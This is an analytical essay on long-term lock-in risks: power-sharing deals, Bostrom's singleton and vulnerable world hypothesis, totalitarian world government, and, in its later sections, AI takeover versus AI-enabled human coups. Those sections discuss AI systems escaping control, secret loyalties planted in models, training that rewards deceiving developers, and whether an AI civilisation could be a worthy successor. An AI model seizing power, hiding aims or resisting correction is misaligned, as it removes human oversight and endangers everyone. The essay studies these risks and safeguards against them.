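Leaders might sign away things whose value they don't understand. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about stock markets, so they quickly sold their vouchers for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. A country could similarly misjudge the value of distant galaxies, give up its claim to them, and never get the chance to correct the mistake.

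Under the later review that Forethought proposes, a country could not escape the deal just because it had turned out to be the stronger side. It would have to show that its reasoning was poor given what it could have known when it signed. That distinction is hard to apply, and a country that regrets the deal can easily claim it reasoned badly when it was only unlucky.

Commenting on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, an EA Forum summary of the paper (Forethought and finm, 2026), Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested a bolder approach. If the parties trust future judges to cancel a bad deal, he wrote, they might trust them to decide most of its terms. The parties would agree now only on general principles of exchange and leave wiser successors to interpret them fairly. This would require much less foresight, but a country that was winning would find it easier to evade a vague promise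 than a precise one.

The objection is weaker if the deal settles only who owns what. Each country could then keep reflecting on how to use its share, and one might correct a mistake the other never noticed. If one country won outright, its mistakes would apply everywhere.

### Continued rivalry and threats

Another commenter, OscarD, worried more than Forethought that two rival powers spreading through space might go to war, threaten each other, or waste resources by racing to claim them. He would prefer them to build one superintelligence together, with each country's values having some influence over its decisions. He thinks one agent could balance different moral views more easily than two agents could bargain.

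Michael Dickens replied that countries willing to cooperate on superintelligence should agree not to build it until there is broad consensus on how to make it safe. That agreement is the better first step because the countries could reverse it later, whereas a joint superintelligence with badly chosen goals might be impossible to correct. But Dickens would postpone the agreement on what superintelligence should do until people know how to build it safely. By then, each country's chances of coming out ahead may have changed, and the stronger one may no longer want to share power.

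Threats could do more harm than waste. In an example from *Convergence and Compromise*, Bob cares deeply about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. She can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her resources. If he gives in, she spends the resources on things he considers worthless, and if he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. Either way, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her. The commitment devices that could enforce a power-sharing deal would also make such threats more credible.

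Forethought warns that carrying out even a few threats could destroy most of the value of the future. If a unit of resources can do a hundred times as much harm as good, the harm from using 1% of resources to carry out threats would outweigh the good from the other 99%. People with the best values may also be the least willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

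Suppose an impartial observer values a peacefully divided world at 60 and a world with one winner at 40. These figures are invented, like those in the earlier test. If dividing the world creates a risk that threats are carried out, leaving the world worth −500, the deal becomes worse than a single winner once that risk exceeds about 3.6%. A single winner has no rival to threaten but might still be cruel. If there is a 2% chance that a single winner would produce an outcome worth −500, the deal remains better until the risk of carried-out threats exceeds about 5.5%.

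A ban on such threats should therefore be among the first terms of any deal. Forethought is not sure that the parties would accept a legal system that reliably prevented these threats, or that such a system would be stable. The side that cared less about the victims would give up a bargaining advantage by agreeing.

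## A permanent world government

Two powers that divide the future between them can still race, threaten and fight each other. A single world authority would end that rivalry, but nobody outside it could correct its mistakes. Few people want a permanent world government for its own sake, but Bostrom has given two reasons why humanity might need one. Unchecked competition could gradually replace people with beings whose lives have no value, and somebody may invent a weapon so cheap and destructive that a world of separate states could not survive it. The economist Bryan Caplan replies that a world government could become one of the worst dangers humanity faces.

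*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can defeat any threat to its supremacy and controls major matters such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist would each qualify. Even a moral code could be a singleton, if its followers favoured one another so consistently that everyone else had reason to join them. Bostrom thinks humanity will probably form a singleton eventually, because political units have grown from bands of hunter-gatherers into nation states and regional alliances.

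### How competition could empty the future

Bostrom (2004) argues in *The Future of Human Evolution* that evolution could eliminate everything people value, even while intelligence and technology keep advancing. Many people assume instead that evolution tends to produce richer and more complex forms of life.

His argument starts with population growth. Average incomes have risen for two centuries because people have fewer children than they could support and because children take years to grow up. Neither limit would apply to uploads, human minds copied onto computers. If a million uploads doubled every month, there would be more than four billion within a year. No economy could grow that fast, so each upload's income would fall until it was barely enough to keep it running. Settling space would not solve the problem, because even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light gains resources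 more slowly than an exponentially growing population needs them.

Minds living at subsistence could not survive if they wasted effort, and much of what makes life worth living might count as waste. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, uploads hire specialised modules to do their arithmetic, then their talking, and finally their decision-making. Uploads who prefer to think for themselves lose out to more efficient competitors. The result may be a rich and busy economy in which nobody is conscious. In another scenario, the workers stay conscious but do only dull, repetitive work, because minds that spent time on music or friendship have died out.

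Animals and people spend effort on display, and some displays are valuable in themselves. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is fit enough to carry it, and a poem may show that its author is clever. Bostrom doubts that the need for display would preserve art and play. Much display exists to attract mates, which uploads would not need to do, and an auditor could inspect a mind directly with much less effort than it takes to write a poem. Some displays are also wasteful, such as ceremonies in which rival chiefs destroyed their own wealth.

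A society could try to prevent ruthless minds from arising, but this might require banning all experiment and self-improvement. It could more easily tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that enjoy their lives. Bostrom thinks that a single country doing this would fall behind. Suppose its economy grows at 2% a year while a ruthless rival of the same size grows at 3%. After 500 years, the country would have less than 1% of their combined wealth. The rival might conquer it, or claim the unowned resources of space first. Only a singleton could maintain such a policy forever, because it has no outside rivals.

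The weakest step is the claim that competition would select against consciousness and enjoyment. Bostrom shows that this could happen but says there is no strong reason to think it would or wouldn't. He also concedes that modules might work well only when closely fitted to one another, in which case something like a human mind could remain the most efficient design. Nobody knows what consciousness contributes to thinking, so nobody can say whether a mind without it could do the same work as efficiently.

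The conclusion that only a singleton could help is also weaker than it sounds. In the example, the kinder country has less than 1% of the total after 500 years, but it is about 20,000 times richer than when it started, and it is ruined only if its neighbours stop respecting its property. Even if they respect it, Bostrom would call the outcome a disaster, because beings with worthless lives would be using nearly all the resources, but it is much better than an empty world. He also allows that if the two kinds of mind fought a war, some minds with worthwhile lives might join the winning alliance. If minds could bind themselves permanently to their allies, these survivors would be safe. He replies that such an alliance would itself be a singleton, but it could be one that does little more than enforce a few basic laws. The argument therefore supports lasting coordination, which may not require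 a world government with control over everything else.

### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back after drawing it.

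The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Nuclear bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world in which a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery would have been enough. In that world, Szilard could not have kept the discovery secret for long, because other physicists would have made it too, and any attempt to warn them would have spread the idea. Governments might have shut physics departments and confiscated glass, but many cities would probably have been destroyed anyway.

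The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, the world has no reliable way to solve its most serious cooperation problems, and people's motives vary widely. Most people pursue their own interests, but a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade.

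| Type of vulnerability | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | A nuclear bomb made of glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong reasons to use a devastating weapon | A nuclear first strike that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate |
| 2b | Very many people gain from acts that each do slight harm | A climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than the real one |
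| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk that people misjudge | A physics experiment that converts the Earth into "strange matter" |

Better policing could stop lone attackers, and global governance could restrain states. The world might need both if a few countries refused to police their own people. Neither offers much protection against a hidden risk, because Bostrom uses that category only for risks that even well-coordinated people would have taken.

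Milder remedies don't work well against the first type. Stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe, and changing people's motives helps little. Suppose 1,000 people would use a new weapon to kill as many others as they could. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation might be anywhere from one to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. The chance that 1,000 is enough is then 75%. Halving the number of attackers to 500 lowers that chance only to about 67%, a reduction of a tenth. Bostrom estimates that halving their number would reduce the risk by 5% or 10%.

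Bostrom therefore considers a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI systems monitor the recordings and alert human officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that at about $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output. He also thinks that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public might support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million were a plotter, that would mean roughly 800,000 innocent prisoners.

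Bostrom doubts that governments would act in time if they waited for a particular danger to appear, since the nuclear powers have spent decades failing to remove a danger they all acknowledge. Someone could publish instructions for a new weapon within days of the discovery behind it, but a surveillance system would take years to build. Governments could build one in advance and leave most of it switched off, though Bostrom admits that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would be dangerous even if nobody intended to use it.

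Bostrom's paper is more cautious than its most famous passage suggests. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false. He also gives no verdict on whether surveillance and global governance would be good overall. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and help a majority suppress unpopular ways of life, and that political progress might end permanently if a harmful ideology captured a world government. He suggests requiring several independent parties to approve any use of the surveillance system. He also argues that building a careful system in calm times might prevent a harsher one from being built in a panic.

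### What critics have said about the urn

Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance. The nuclear record gives him some support. By Bostrom's own account, only nine states have nuclear weapons, and no terrorist group is believed ever to have had one. But this record is weak evidence about inventions that don't need rare materials, and a single black ball would prove the optimists wrong.

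Participants in a discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an EA Forum essay, considered an easily made pathogen that could kill billions. One argued that mass surveillance would be unnecessary because very good vaccines, protective equipment or stronger immune systems would also work. He also doubted that any familiar kind of government would use surveillance to stop the pandemic without doing more harm later. Another participant accused him of exaggerating what Bostrom recommends.

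That accusation is fair about the Panopticon, because Bostrom describes what safety would require without saying that safety is worth that sacrifice. The point about vaccines is good, but vaccines only help if they arrive before the weapon. Bostrom already treats a vulnerability as closed once people can stop the damage at reasonable cost. This seems achievable for a pathogen but may never be for a nuclear explosion.

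### How totalitarian regimes have ended

Caplan's chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), is about regimes that try to remake human nature by terror, such as those of Stalin, Hitler and Mao. He estimates that more than 100 million civilians died under such regimes. None of the main ones lasted very long, and Caplan asks whether this was inevitable or lucky.

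Popular resistance had little to do with the end of Nazi and Communist rule. Hitler faced no serious internal opposition as dictator, and Communist rule was most secure when Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people. After Stalin's death, the Soviet government could keep the country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. Foreign armies destroyed the Nazi regime, but only after Hitler had started wars that his own generals were reluctant to fight. Caplan thinks a less aggressive Hitler would probably have ruled for life.

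The Soviet Union and China changed course when new leaders took over. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers and killed far fewer people than Stalin had. His successors restored some of the old discipline, but as the veterans of Stalin's time grew old, the party gave the leadership to Gorbachev, whose reforms ended in the collapse of the state. Deng Xiaoping turned China towards markets within a few years of Mao's death. On Caplan's account, these systems could have carried on, but their new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice the lives and wealth needed to sustain them.

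Those leaders had changed partly because free countries existed. Senior officials, including future leaders, were the people most likely to travel abroad, where they could see that others were richer and happier. A totalitarian regime could prevent this by cutting itself off, as North Korea and Communist Albania did. But an isolated country learns little and grows slowly, so in time its neighbours can overpower it.

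A totalitarian world government would not face this choice. Its officials would have no freer society to compare with their own, and it could stagnate for centuries without anyone overtaking it. It might even prefer to stagnate, because banning all change is easier than banning only the changes that threaten the regime. Caplan notes that a few totalitarian states could also be stable together, as in Orwell's *1984*, if no free country remained.

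The world government would still have to manage succession, and Caplan expects technology to help. Brain scans or genetic tests might keep sceptics out of the party, and drugs that stopped ageing might make succession unnecessary. He is less worried about surveillance, because ordinary dissidents were never the main danger to these regimes. He may be underestimating it, because Bostrom's tags would record officials as well as citizens, and the government could search years of private conversations for officials who might become reformers like Gorbachev.

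Caplan expects any world government to start as a democracy, perhaps growing out of regional unions like the European Union. Bostrom suggested to him that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present order does. Caplan answered that the democratic government could itself become totalitarian, leaving no free country to act as a safety valve. He thought it highly unlikely that one country could keep an AI breakthrough to itself long enough to subdue the rest, though people who take the possibility of a decisive strategic advantage seriously would dispute this.

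Even a world government that stayed democratic would remove an important protection. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* argues that people harmed by the government's policies could not escape them by moving elsewhere. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it. Unhappy people could then move between these societies, but only as long as the central government allowed it.

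In a 2008 post on the economics website Econlib, Caplan repeated his estimate of a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He acknowledged that this involved a lot of guesswork. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation.

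Someone deciding whether to create a world government needs to know how likely it would be to become totalitarian. Caplan's 5% is instead the chance that a world government arises multiplied by the chance that it then becomes a lasting tyranny. That second chance is 10% if a world government has a 50% chance of arising, and 25% if it has a 20% chance. The law professor Ilya Somin guessed on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy that the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two of a world government's creation is "far less than 50%". These figures are too rough to give a precise estimate, but anywhere between 1% and 25% seems defensible for the chance that a world government would become totalitarian.

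### The test in both directions

A world government would make nuclear war less likely and pandemics easier to manage, but the essay *Singleton* points out that a stable world tyranny would itself be an existential risk. The break-even test therefore has to include both the catastrophe the government might prevent and the one it might cause.

Suppose a good open future is worth 100. A permanent world government that stays decent is worth 80, because it loses some diversity and some chances to correct mistakes, while permanent totalitarianism is worth −100. If x is the chance that the government becomes totalitarian, the government's expected value is 80 − 180 × x. Assume for now that it reliably prevents the catastrophe it was meant to prevent, and that totalitarianism is impossible without it. The table gives the probability of catastrophe above which the world government is the better choice.

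| What happens without a world government | x = 1% | x = 10% | x = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disaster from which civilisation largely recovers (worth 90) | Never | Never | Never |
| Extinction, or a busy world with nobody conscious in it (worth 0) | 22% | 38% | 65% |
| Suffering on an astronomical scale (worth −500) | 4% | 6% | 11% |

The top row matters because Bostrom's definition of devastation includes disasters that civilisation could survive. The death of 15% of humanity would kill about 1.2 billion people, and preventing it could justify severe emergency measures. But if the survivors could rebuild within a century or two, preventing those deaths could not justify a permanent loss of 20. A permanent government makes more sense if the survivors would face the same danger again. In Bostrom's example, the knowledge of how to make an easy nuclear bomb would survive the destruction, and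 a recovering civilisation might destroy itself again.

The thresholds are higher if the government's protection is imperfect. If it only halved the chance of extinction, the 38% in the middle row would become 55%. A totalitarian government might reduce the risk even less, because its officials would be afraid to report bad news. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Caplan adds that such regimes can be very effective against dangers they take seriously, as when Stalin built nuclear weapons with amazing speed.

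The test can also show how much risk of tyranny is acceptable for a given risk of extinction. If extinction has a 50% chance without a world government, the government is worth having as long as its chance of becoming totalitarian is below about 17%. If extinction has a 30% chance, the limit is about 6%. On these figures, a permanent world government is not worth having if the chance of extinction without it is much lower than 20%, even if the government were certain to stay decent.

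A divided world might also produce a tyranny, since one state could conquer the others. With a 30% chance of extinction and a 10% chance that a world government would turn totalitarian, the open future is worth 70 and the government 62. But if the open future also has a 5% chance of ending in a world tyranny, its value falls to 60, slightly below the government's. The comparison therefore depends on how much a world government would add to the risk of tyranny. Caplan and Bostrom disagree about this more than about how bad tyranny would be.

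The two dangers also differ in how much warning they would give. Evolutionary loss might be visible for some time, as more and more work passed to minds that enjoyed nothing. People could therefore wait to see whether it was happening, though not indefinitely, because uploads might multiply within months and nobody could recall the first fleets of colonists. A cheap weapon could appear with only days of warning, which favours preparing early. But if someone later invented an affordable defence, the danger would end and a permanent government would remain in place after the reason for it had gone.

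### Narrower institutions

Bostrom himself recommends starting with partial measures. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed to own a DNA synthesis machine. Laboratories could check the backgrounds of staff who handle dangerous organisms, and suppliers could check who their customers were. Researchers could avoid working on some inventions, such as cheaper ways to enrich uranium with lasers. Governments and funders could try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, such as systems that detect outbreaks early.

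Countries have already dealt with some dangers of this kind without a world government. Chlorofluorocarbons were useful chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and individual users had little reason to give them up. Countries phased them out under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. During the Cold War, the superpowers reduced the temptation to strike first by hiding nuclear missiles in submarines, which an attacker could not expect to destroy. Both successes were partly due to luck. Substitutes for the chemicals were available, and Bostrom points out that submarines might have been easy to track.

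Narrower rules could also weaken the evolutionary argument. Uploads would compete less fiercely if every country required people to provide each new copy with enough to live on. A treaty that assigned ownership of distant resources before anyone reached them would leave less for the fastest-growing minds to seize. Both rules would work only if nearly every capable country took part and there were some way to detect secret copying. Bostrom might call the result a singleton if the rules were strong enough, but it would not need to control schools, speech or most taxes.

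Caplan would be suspicious even of this. In his example, countries set up a global environmental agency to avoid negotiating a separate treaty for every problem. Since environmental policy affects almost every industry, the agency gradually takes over much of what national governments do. This is a good reason to create a separate body for each danger, each with its own members and budget, no army, and a right for countries to leave. The Montreal Protocol has been in force since 1989 without taking over the work of national governments.

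Specialised bodies would be least useful against a weapon that anyone could make from ordinary materials, because there would be no suppliers to inspect or laboratories to license. If no defence against such a weapon existed, something close to Bostrom's Panopticon might be the only protection. Nobody has shown that such a weapon is possible, and a system built to stop it would have to monitor everyone on Earth for as long as the danger lasted.

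## AI takeover and human dictatorship

Restricting a dangerous technology to a few trusted people makes accidents less likely but gives those people more power. With advanced AI, either an accident or a concentration of power could end in a permanent lock-in. In an AI takeover, AI systems escape human control and run civilisation for their own purposes. In a human takeover, one person or a small group uses obedient AI systems to seize and keep power. Some policies that would help prevent an AI takeover would make a human takeover more likely, so evaluating them means comparing two bad lock-ins.

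### How obedient AI could help a dictator

Dictators have always needed soldiers to fire on crowds and officials to collect taxes, so a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. AI systems that could do these jobs would remove that obstacle. MacAskill warns in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* that even democracies could become autocratic once their economies and armies no longer need human labour.

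That essay summarises three dangers from *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. A president or chief executive could have AI systems built to be loyal to him instead of to the institution he leads. Someone could give a military AI system a secret loyalty that inspectors can't detect, so that it behaved normally until he needed it. Or a small group could have sole access to the systems that are best at strategy, cyberwarfare and weapons development.

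A government that mainly feared losing control of AI might make these dangers worse. Companies tend to neglect safety when they race, so the government might merge them into one project with a large lead and time to test each system. If ten developers each had an independent 2% chance of building a system that took over, the total risk would be about 18%, compared with 2% for a single developer. This comparison overstates the advantage of a single developer, because the other developers' systems might help stop one that tried to take over. But the single project would decide whom its AI obeyed. Even if the AI had a written constitution, MacAskill says the most obvious arrangement would let the project's governing board interpret unclear passages and decide whether to change them. The project's secrecy would keep out journalists and legislators as well as thieves.

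Developers face a similar problem when they design an AI system. MacAskill distinguishes "value-alignment", meaning that the AI wants to do good, from "corrigibility", meaning that it accepts correction from people. If a corrigible system turns out to have bad values, somebody can retrain it. But a system that accepted every instruction from its owner would also help him overthrow the government. A system with firm morals of its own might refuse to help, but it might also refuse correction when its morals were mistaken.

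MacAskill thinks this can force a choice between the two aims. He would like AI systems to be uncertain about morality and motivated to find out what is good, but he doubts that companies will build them that way. Companies want models whose moral judgements are predictable and uncontroversial, and fear of losing control gives them another reason to avoid more independent models.

Spreading control widely also creates risks. If many companies and countries have the most capable systems, the least careful of them can endanger everyone, and thieves have more places to steal the systems from. More people could also use AI to design weapons. A country that builds up its own AI industry to avoid being dominated by a rival may speed up the AI race, and MacAskill admits that some of his suggestions for preventing autocracy could have this effect.

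### Whether an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one

AI systems that disempowered or killed humanity would probably build a growing civilisation of their own. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill concludes that anyone who calls AI takeover bad in the long run has to judge that this civilisation would be worse than a human-run one, because preferring some civilisation to none isn't enough. He suspects that most readers will make that judgement, but he sees no strong reason to think people can make it and yet can't judge whether American or Chinese dominance would be better for the distant future.

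Killing billions of people would be a terrible wrong whatever came afterwards, which is reason enough to prevent it when prevention has few downsides. Comparing the long-run outcomes of AI takeover and human dictatorship matters when prevention makes a permanent dictatorship more likely.

In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered whether an unaligned AI, one that isn't trying to do what people want, could still be a good successor to humanity. In one thought experiment, people simulate the Earth until evolution produces a civilisation, then hand the real world over to it. Nobody would have designed that civilisation's values, but what it built might still be worth having. Christiano thought that which AI systems would make good successors might be the most important question in moral philosophy at the time, partly because it was urgent.

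He was less hopeful about the AI systems that people might actually build. He thought comparing AI to a company was as accurate as comparing it to humanity's child, which is how people who would happily let AI inherit the universe tend to think of it. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, an EA Forum essay, quotes him as writing that imagining "automated PepsiCo spreading throughout the universe" was as realistic as imagining AI systems making their own strange kind of art.

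The EA Forum essay itself is more sympathetic to unaligned AI. It starts from total utilitarianism, which seeks to maximize total wellbeing, whether human or not. A system that wanted only paperclips might get real satisfaction from making them, as a person might from owning a luxury watch. Consciousness may also not be rare. Many people believe that octopuses and humans are both conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago.

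Humans might not use the universe especially well. Few people are total utilitarians, and the essay predicts that people in control of obedient AI would spend most of their resources on comfort for themselves and their families. The number of conscious minds would then depend mainly on whether such minds were efficient workers, as it would under unaligned AI. A Forethought newsletter defends handing decisions to AI systems that pursue the good, partly because the future is otherwise likely to fall far short of what it could be. But that defence applies only to systems that do pursue the good, and if a system seized power against its makers' wishes, they would have little reason to think it was one of them.

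These arguments show that an AI civilisation could be valuable, but they don't make it likely to be as good as a human one. An AI that cared only about paperclips would create happiness only to the extent that this helped it make paperclips, and it might create suffering for the same reason. Pain guides animals' behaviour effectively, and an AI with no sympathy for its workers would have no reason to spare them pain that made them more productive. A human civilisation would at least contain some people who objected. The case for neutrality also depends on total utilitarianism. Even according to the essay, making AI share human preferences is much more clearly worthwhile for anyone who gives special weight to the people alive today.

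### Which takeover would be worse

Someone who generally prefers human civilisation to AI civilisation might still prefer an AI takeover to a human dictatorship, because a dictator is not a typical human. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad. He presents this as a rough research note and invites criticism.

Davidson first compares how humans and AI systems acquire their characters. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and people still profit from selfish acts that nobody sees. Developers can monitor an AI system constantly during training, and they work hard to reward it for being honest and kind. To him, the systems of early 2025 seemed much nicer than most people. He acknowledges that developers may end up rewarding more advanced systems for tricking them into thinking a task went well.

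However, most people and most AI systems will never seize power, so their average character may be a poor guide to the character of those that do. Suppose there are three equally likely kinds of AI, whose values score 90, 80 and 10 out of 100, and three equally likely kinds of human, whose values score 60, 50 and 40. The AI systems average 60 and the humans average 50. But if only those who score below 45 would seize power, the AI that does so scores 10 and the human scores 40. Davidson thinks something like this could happen, because people know much less about the values of future AI systems than about those of other people.

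He doubts that the effect is as large as this example suggests, because willingness to seize power depends more on a lack of respect for law and other people's freedom than on bad long-term aims. Training might fail to make an AI cooperative but still make it care about human welfare. MacAskill suggests that an AI that cared somewhat about humanity might take over without violence and leave people a flourishing society on Earth, while using the resources beyond the solar system.

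MacAskill thinks extremely bad outcomes, such as a ruler torturing his enemies for entertainment, are more likely under a dictator than if an average person took power, because sadists and psychopaths are overrepresented among likely dictators. Davidson agrees that sadism and revenge are much more likely in a human than in an AI with alien aims. He also worries that a human ruler would make serious mistakes, for instance in handling threats from rivals, though a ruler who took good advice from AI could avoid these mistakes. Dictatorship would also end most moral trade, because people with different values would have nothing to bargain with. An AI takeover could do the same, so this counts against dictatorship only in comparison with a free society.

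Even a bad ruler would probably share ordinary human tastes for love, friendship and games. Many cruel people are cruel because they gain from it, and a ruler with complete security and almost unlimited wealth would have less to gain. MacAskill accepts that a dictator might later reflect on his values or give up power, but thinks dictatorship makes extensive reflection less likely.

Future AI systems may also be less kind than early chatbots. As developers run out of internet text, they may train AI mainly on automated tasks such as programming and research, where rewards depend on results. Davidson expects this to encourage drives such as making steady progress, using resources well and keeping code organised. If a system driven mainly by these seized power, it might build something as empty as Christiano's automated company. But Davidson expects the rest of the training to preserve some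 kindness, enough to create a good deal of value by human standards.

Davidson's note, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, also appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site with a strong interest in AI. A commenter there who had been at the Center on Long-Term Risk recalled that people at that organisation often discussed the subject. He also remembered that several LessWrong users had already reached the opposite conclusion, that a human takeover was probably better in expectation.

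The evidence for either ranking is thin. Davidson's evidence about AI character comes from systems that were not trying to take over the world, and the historical evidence about dictators comes from men who had enemies to fear and would eventually die. People who worry most about deliberate cruelty have good reason to fear the dictator more. Those who care most about humanity's survival should probably fear the AI more, because most rulers would want some people around, though Davidson notes that a few might not mind human extinction.

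### A policy that trades one risk for the other

Suppose a government is considering merging its AI companies into a single secure project. The merger would cut the chance of an AI takeover from 20% to 10% but raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 5% to 9% (these figures are invented). The chance of avoiding both would rise from 75% to 81%, which makes the merger look attractive.

Let A be the value lost in an AI takeover, compared with a future that avoids both outcomes, and let D be the value lost in a dictatorship. The merger gains 0.10 × A and costs 0.04 × D. It is therefore worthwhile only if:

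D / A < 0.10 / 0.04 = 2.5

The merger stops being worthwhile when a dictatorship would lose more than two and a half times as much value as an AI takeover would.

If the good future is worth 100 and an AI takeover leads to a world worth 20, A is 80. The break-even value of D is then 200. The dictatorship is worth −100 at that point, and the expected value is 74 with or without the merger. If the dictatorship is worth 0, the merger raises the expected value from 79 to 83. If the dictatorship is worth −500, the merger lowers the expected value from 54 to 38.

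| Value of the future after an AI takeover | Value of a dictatorship below which the merger does harm |
|---|---|
| 80 | 50 |
| 20 | −100 |
| 0 | −150 |
| −100 | −400 |

Someone who thinks an AI civilisation would be nearly as good as a free human one (the top row) should oppose the merger even if the dictatorship would be fairly comfortable. Someone who expects AI to fill the universe with suffering workers should support it unless the dictatorship would be far worse than an empty world. People who agree on every probability can therefore still disagree about the merger because they disagree about the moral value of AI.

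The value of a dictatorship has to be an average over the people who might become dictator. Suppose most of them would create a stagnant world worth 20, the same as an AI takeover, but a cruel few would create one worth −1,000. The merger does harm if the chance of a cruel dictator is more than about 12%. If an AI takeover also had a 2% chance of leading to a world worth −1,000, this threshold would rise to about 17%.

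A human coup can also turn into an AI takeover. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter argued that people who use AI to seize a country have to trust it with the job and can't easily use other people to control it at the same time. A misaligned system could then keep the power. Suppose AI systems kept power in one of every five extra coups the merger caused. The four-point rise in the risk of dictatorship would come with a one-point rise in the risk of AI takeover, so the merger would reduce the risk of AI takeover by nine points instead of ten. The break-even ratio would fall from 2.5 to 2.25.

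### Measures that lower both risks

If coups give misaligned AI an opportunity, making coups harder should reduce the risks of both AI takeover and human dictatorship. MacAskill suggests requiring AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. Developers would test these refusals thoroughly, and security rules would limit what even senior executives could do with the systems.

Training AI to refuse to help with a power grab need not make it harder to correct, because a system can refuse an order without resisting shutdown. A system that won't help a president cancel an election but lets engineers switch it off is less useful to a dictator and no more dangerous in itself. But a plotter could retrain the system to remove the refusal and try again. Changes to the system's rules should therefore need the approval of several people who don't answer to one another, such as a judge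 and members of opposing parties. A ruler who already controlled the courts and the legislature could get around this protection, so countries would need to establish it early.

Inspectors who looked for secret loyalties in AI systems would also help with both dangers. A loyalty a plotter has planted in a system and a goal the system acquired by accident are both hidden aims, so better methods for detecting one might reveal the other. The inspectors would need access that the company or ministry in charge could not withdraw if the inspections found something embarrassing.

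Governments could also buy military AI from several suppliers and have more than one branch of government oversee it. No single executive could then use the whole army to seize power, and a fault in one supplier's systems would be less likely to affect the whole army. This works less well if the suppliers use the same underlying model. Each additional supplier also raises the chance of an accident, so all of them should have to pass the same safety tests.

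Leaving computing power divided among companies would have similar advantages. MacAskill estimates that if companies merged their stocks after AI had begun to improve itself rapidly, the biggest training runs would quickly have about three times as much computing power. Keeping the stocks apart would slow development at a dangerous moment and leave several organisations with some influence. He also recommends keeping human decisions essential to AI development for as long as possible. This would give people more chances to notice a misbehaving system, and anyone plotting to seize power would still need the cooperation of colleagues, who might refuse.

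A project run by a coalition of democracies could keep much of the safety advantage of a merger without putting one government in charge. If it cut the risk of AI takeover by the same ten points but raised the risk of dictatorship by only one point, the break-even ratio would rise from 2.5 to 10. The smaller members would need some way to resist the largest. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan already supply essential parts of the chip industry, and new factories take years to build, so the leading country could not quickly replace them. A coalition that excluded China might still provoke a race, which would bring back some of the danger the coalition was meant to reduce.

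Other measures would make takeover less attractive to AI systems. MacAskill suggests making them averse to risk, so that an uncertain takeover attempt would have little appeal, or paying them for their work. Neither measure requires AI systems to obey an owner completely, so neither makes them more useful to a dictator. Payment would need care, though. MacAskill warns that giving AI systems too many rights too early could make it harder to keep control of them.

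Training can also affect how a system would behave if these safeguards failed. Davidson suggests training AI programmers in simulated companies, where they would deal with colleagues and customers instead of working alone. Besides checking whether a system's code worked, evaluators would sometimes judge how honestly and considerately it had behaved. He thinks such a system would be less likely to seize power and more likely to use it well if it did. It might also be less willing to help a human seize power, provided its owner could not easily train the decency out of it.

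## Human extinction and the option value argument

Human extinction is the most final lock-in, because an extinct species can't return, while a dictatorship or an AI civilisation could in principle change course. Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent everything good that later generations might do. It would also prevent any s-risk that those generations might cause, so some people ask whether it could be a bad lock-in that blocks something worse. For most writers on the subject, the practical question is how to divide effort between preventing extinction and improving the future if humanity survives.

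### Surviving in order to decide later

According to the option value argument, people who are unsure whether the future will be good should keep humanity going, learn more, and let their descendants decide whether to continue. Their descendants can still choose to let humanity die out if the future looks bad, but nobody can reverse extinction. The forest owner who waits to learn what the forest is worth reasons in a similar way. The argument could persuade even a pessimist, who only has to accept that the future might be good and that later generations could tell whether it will be.

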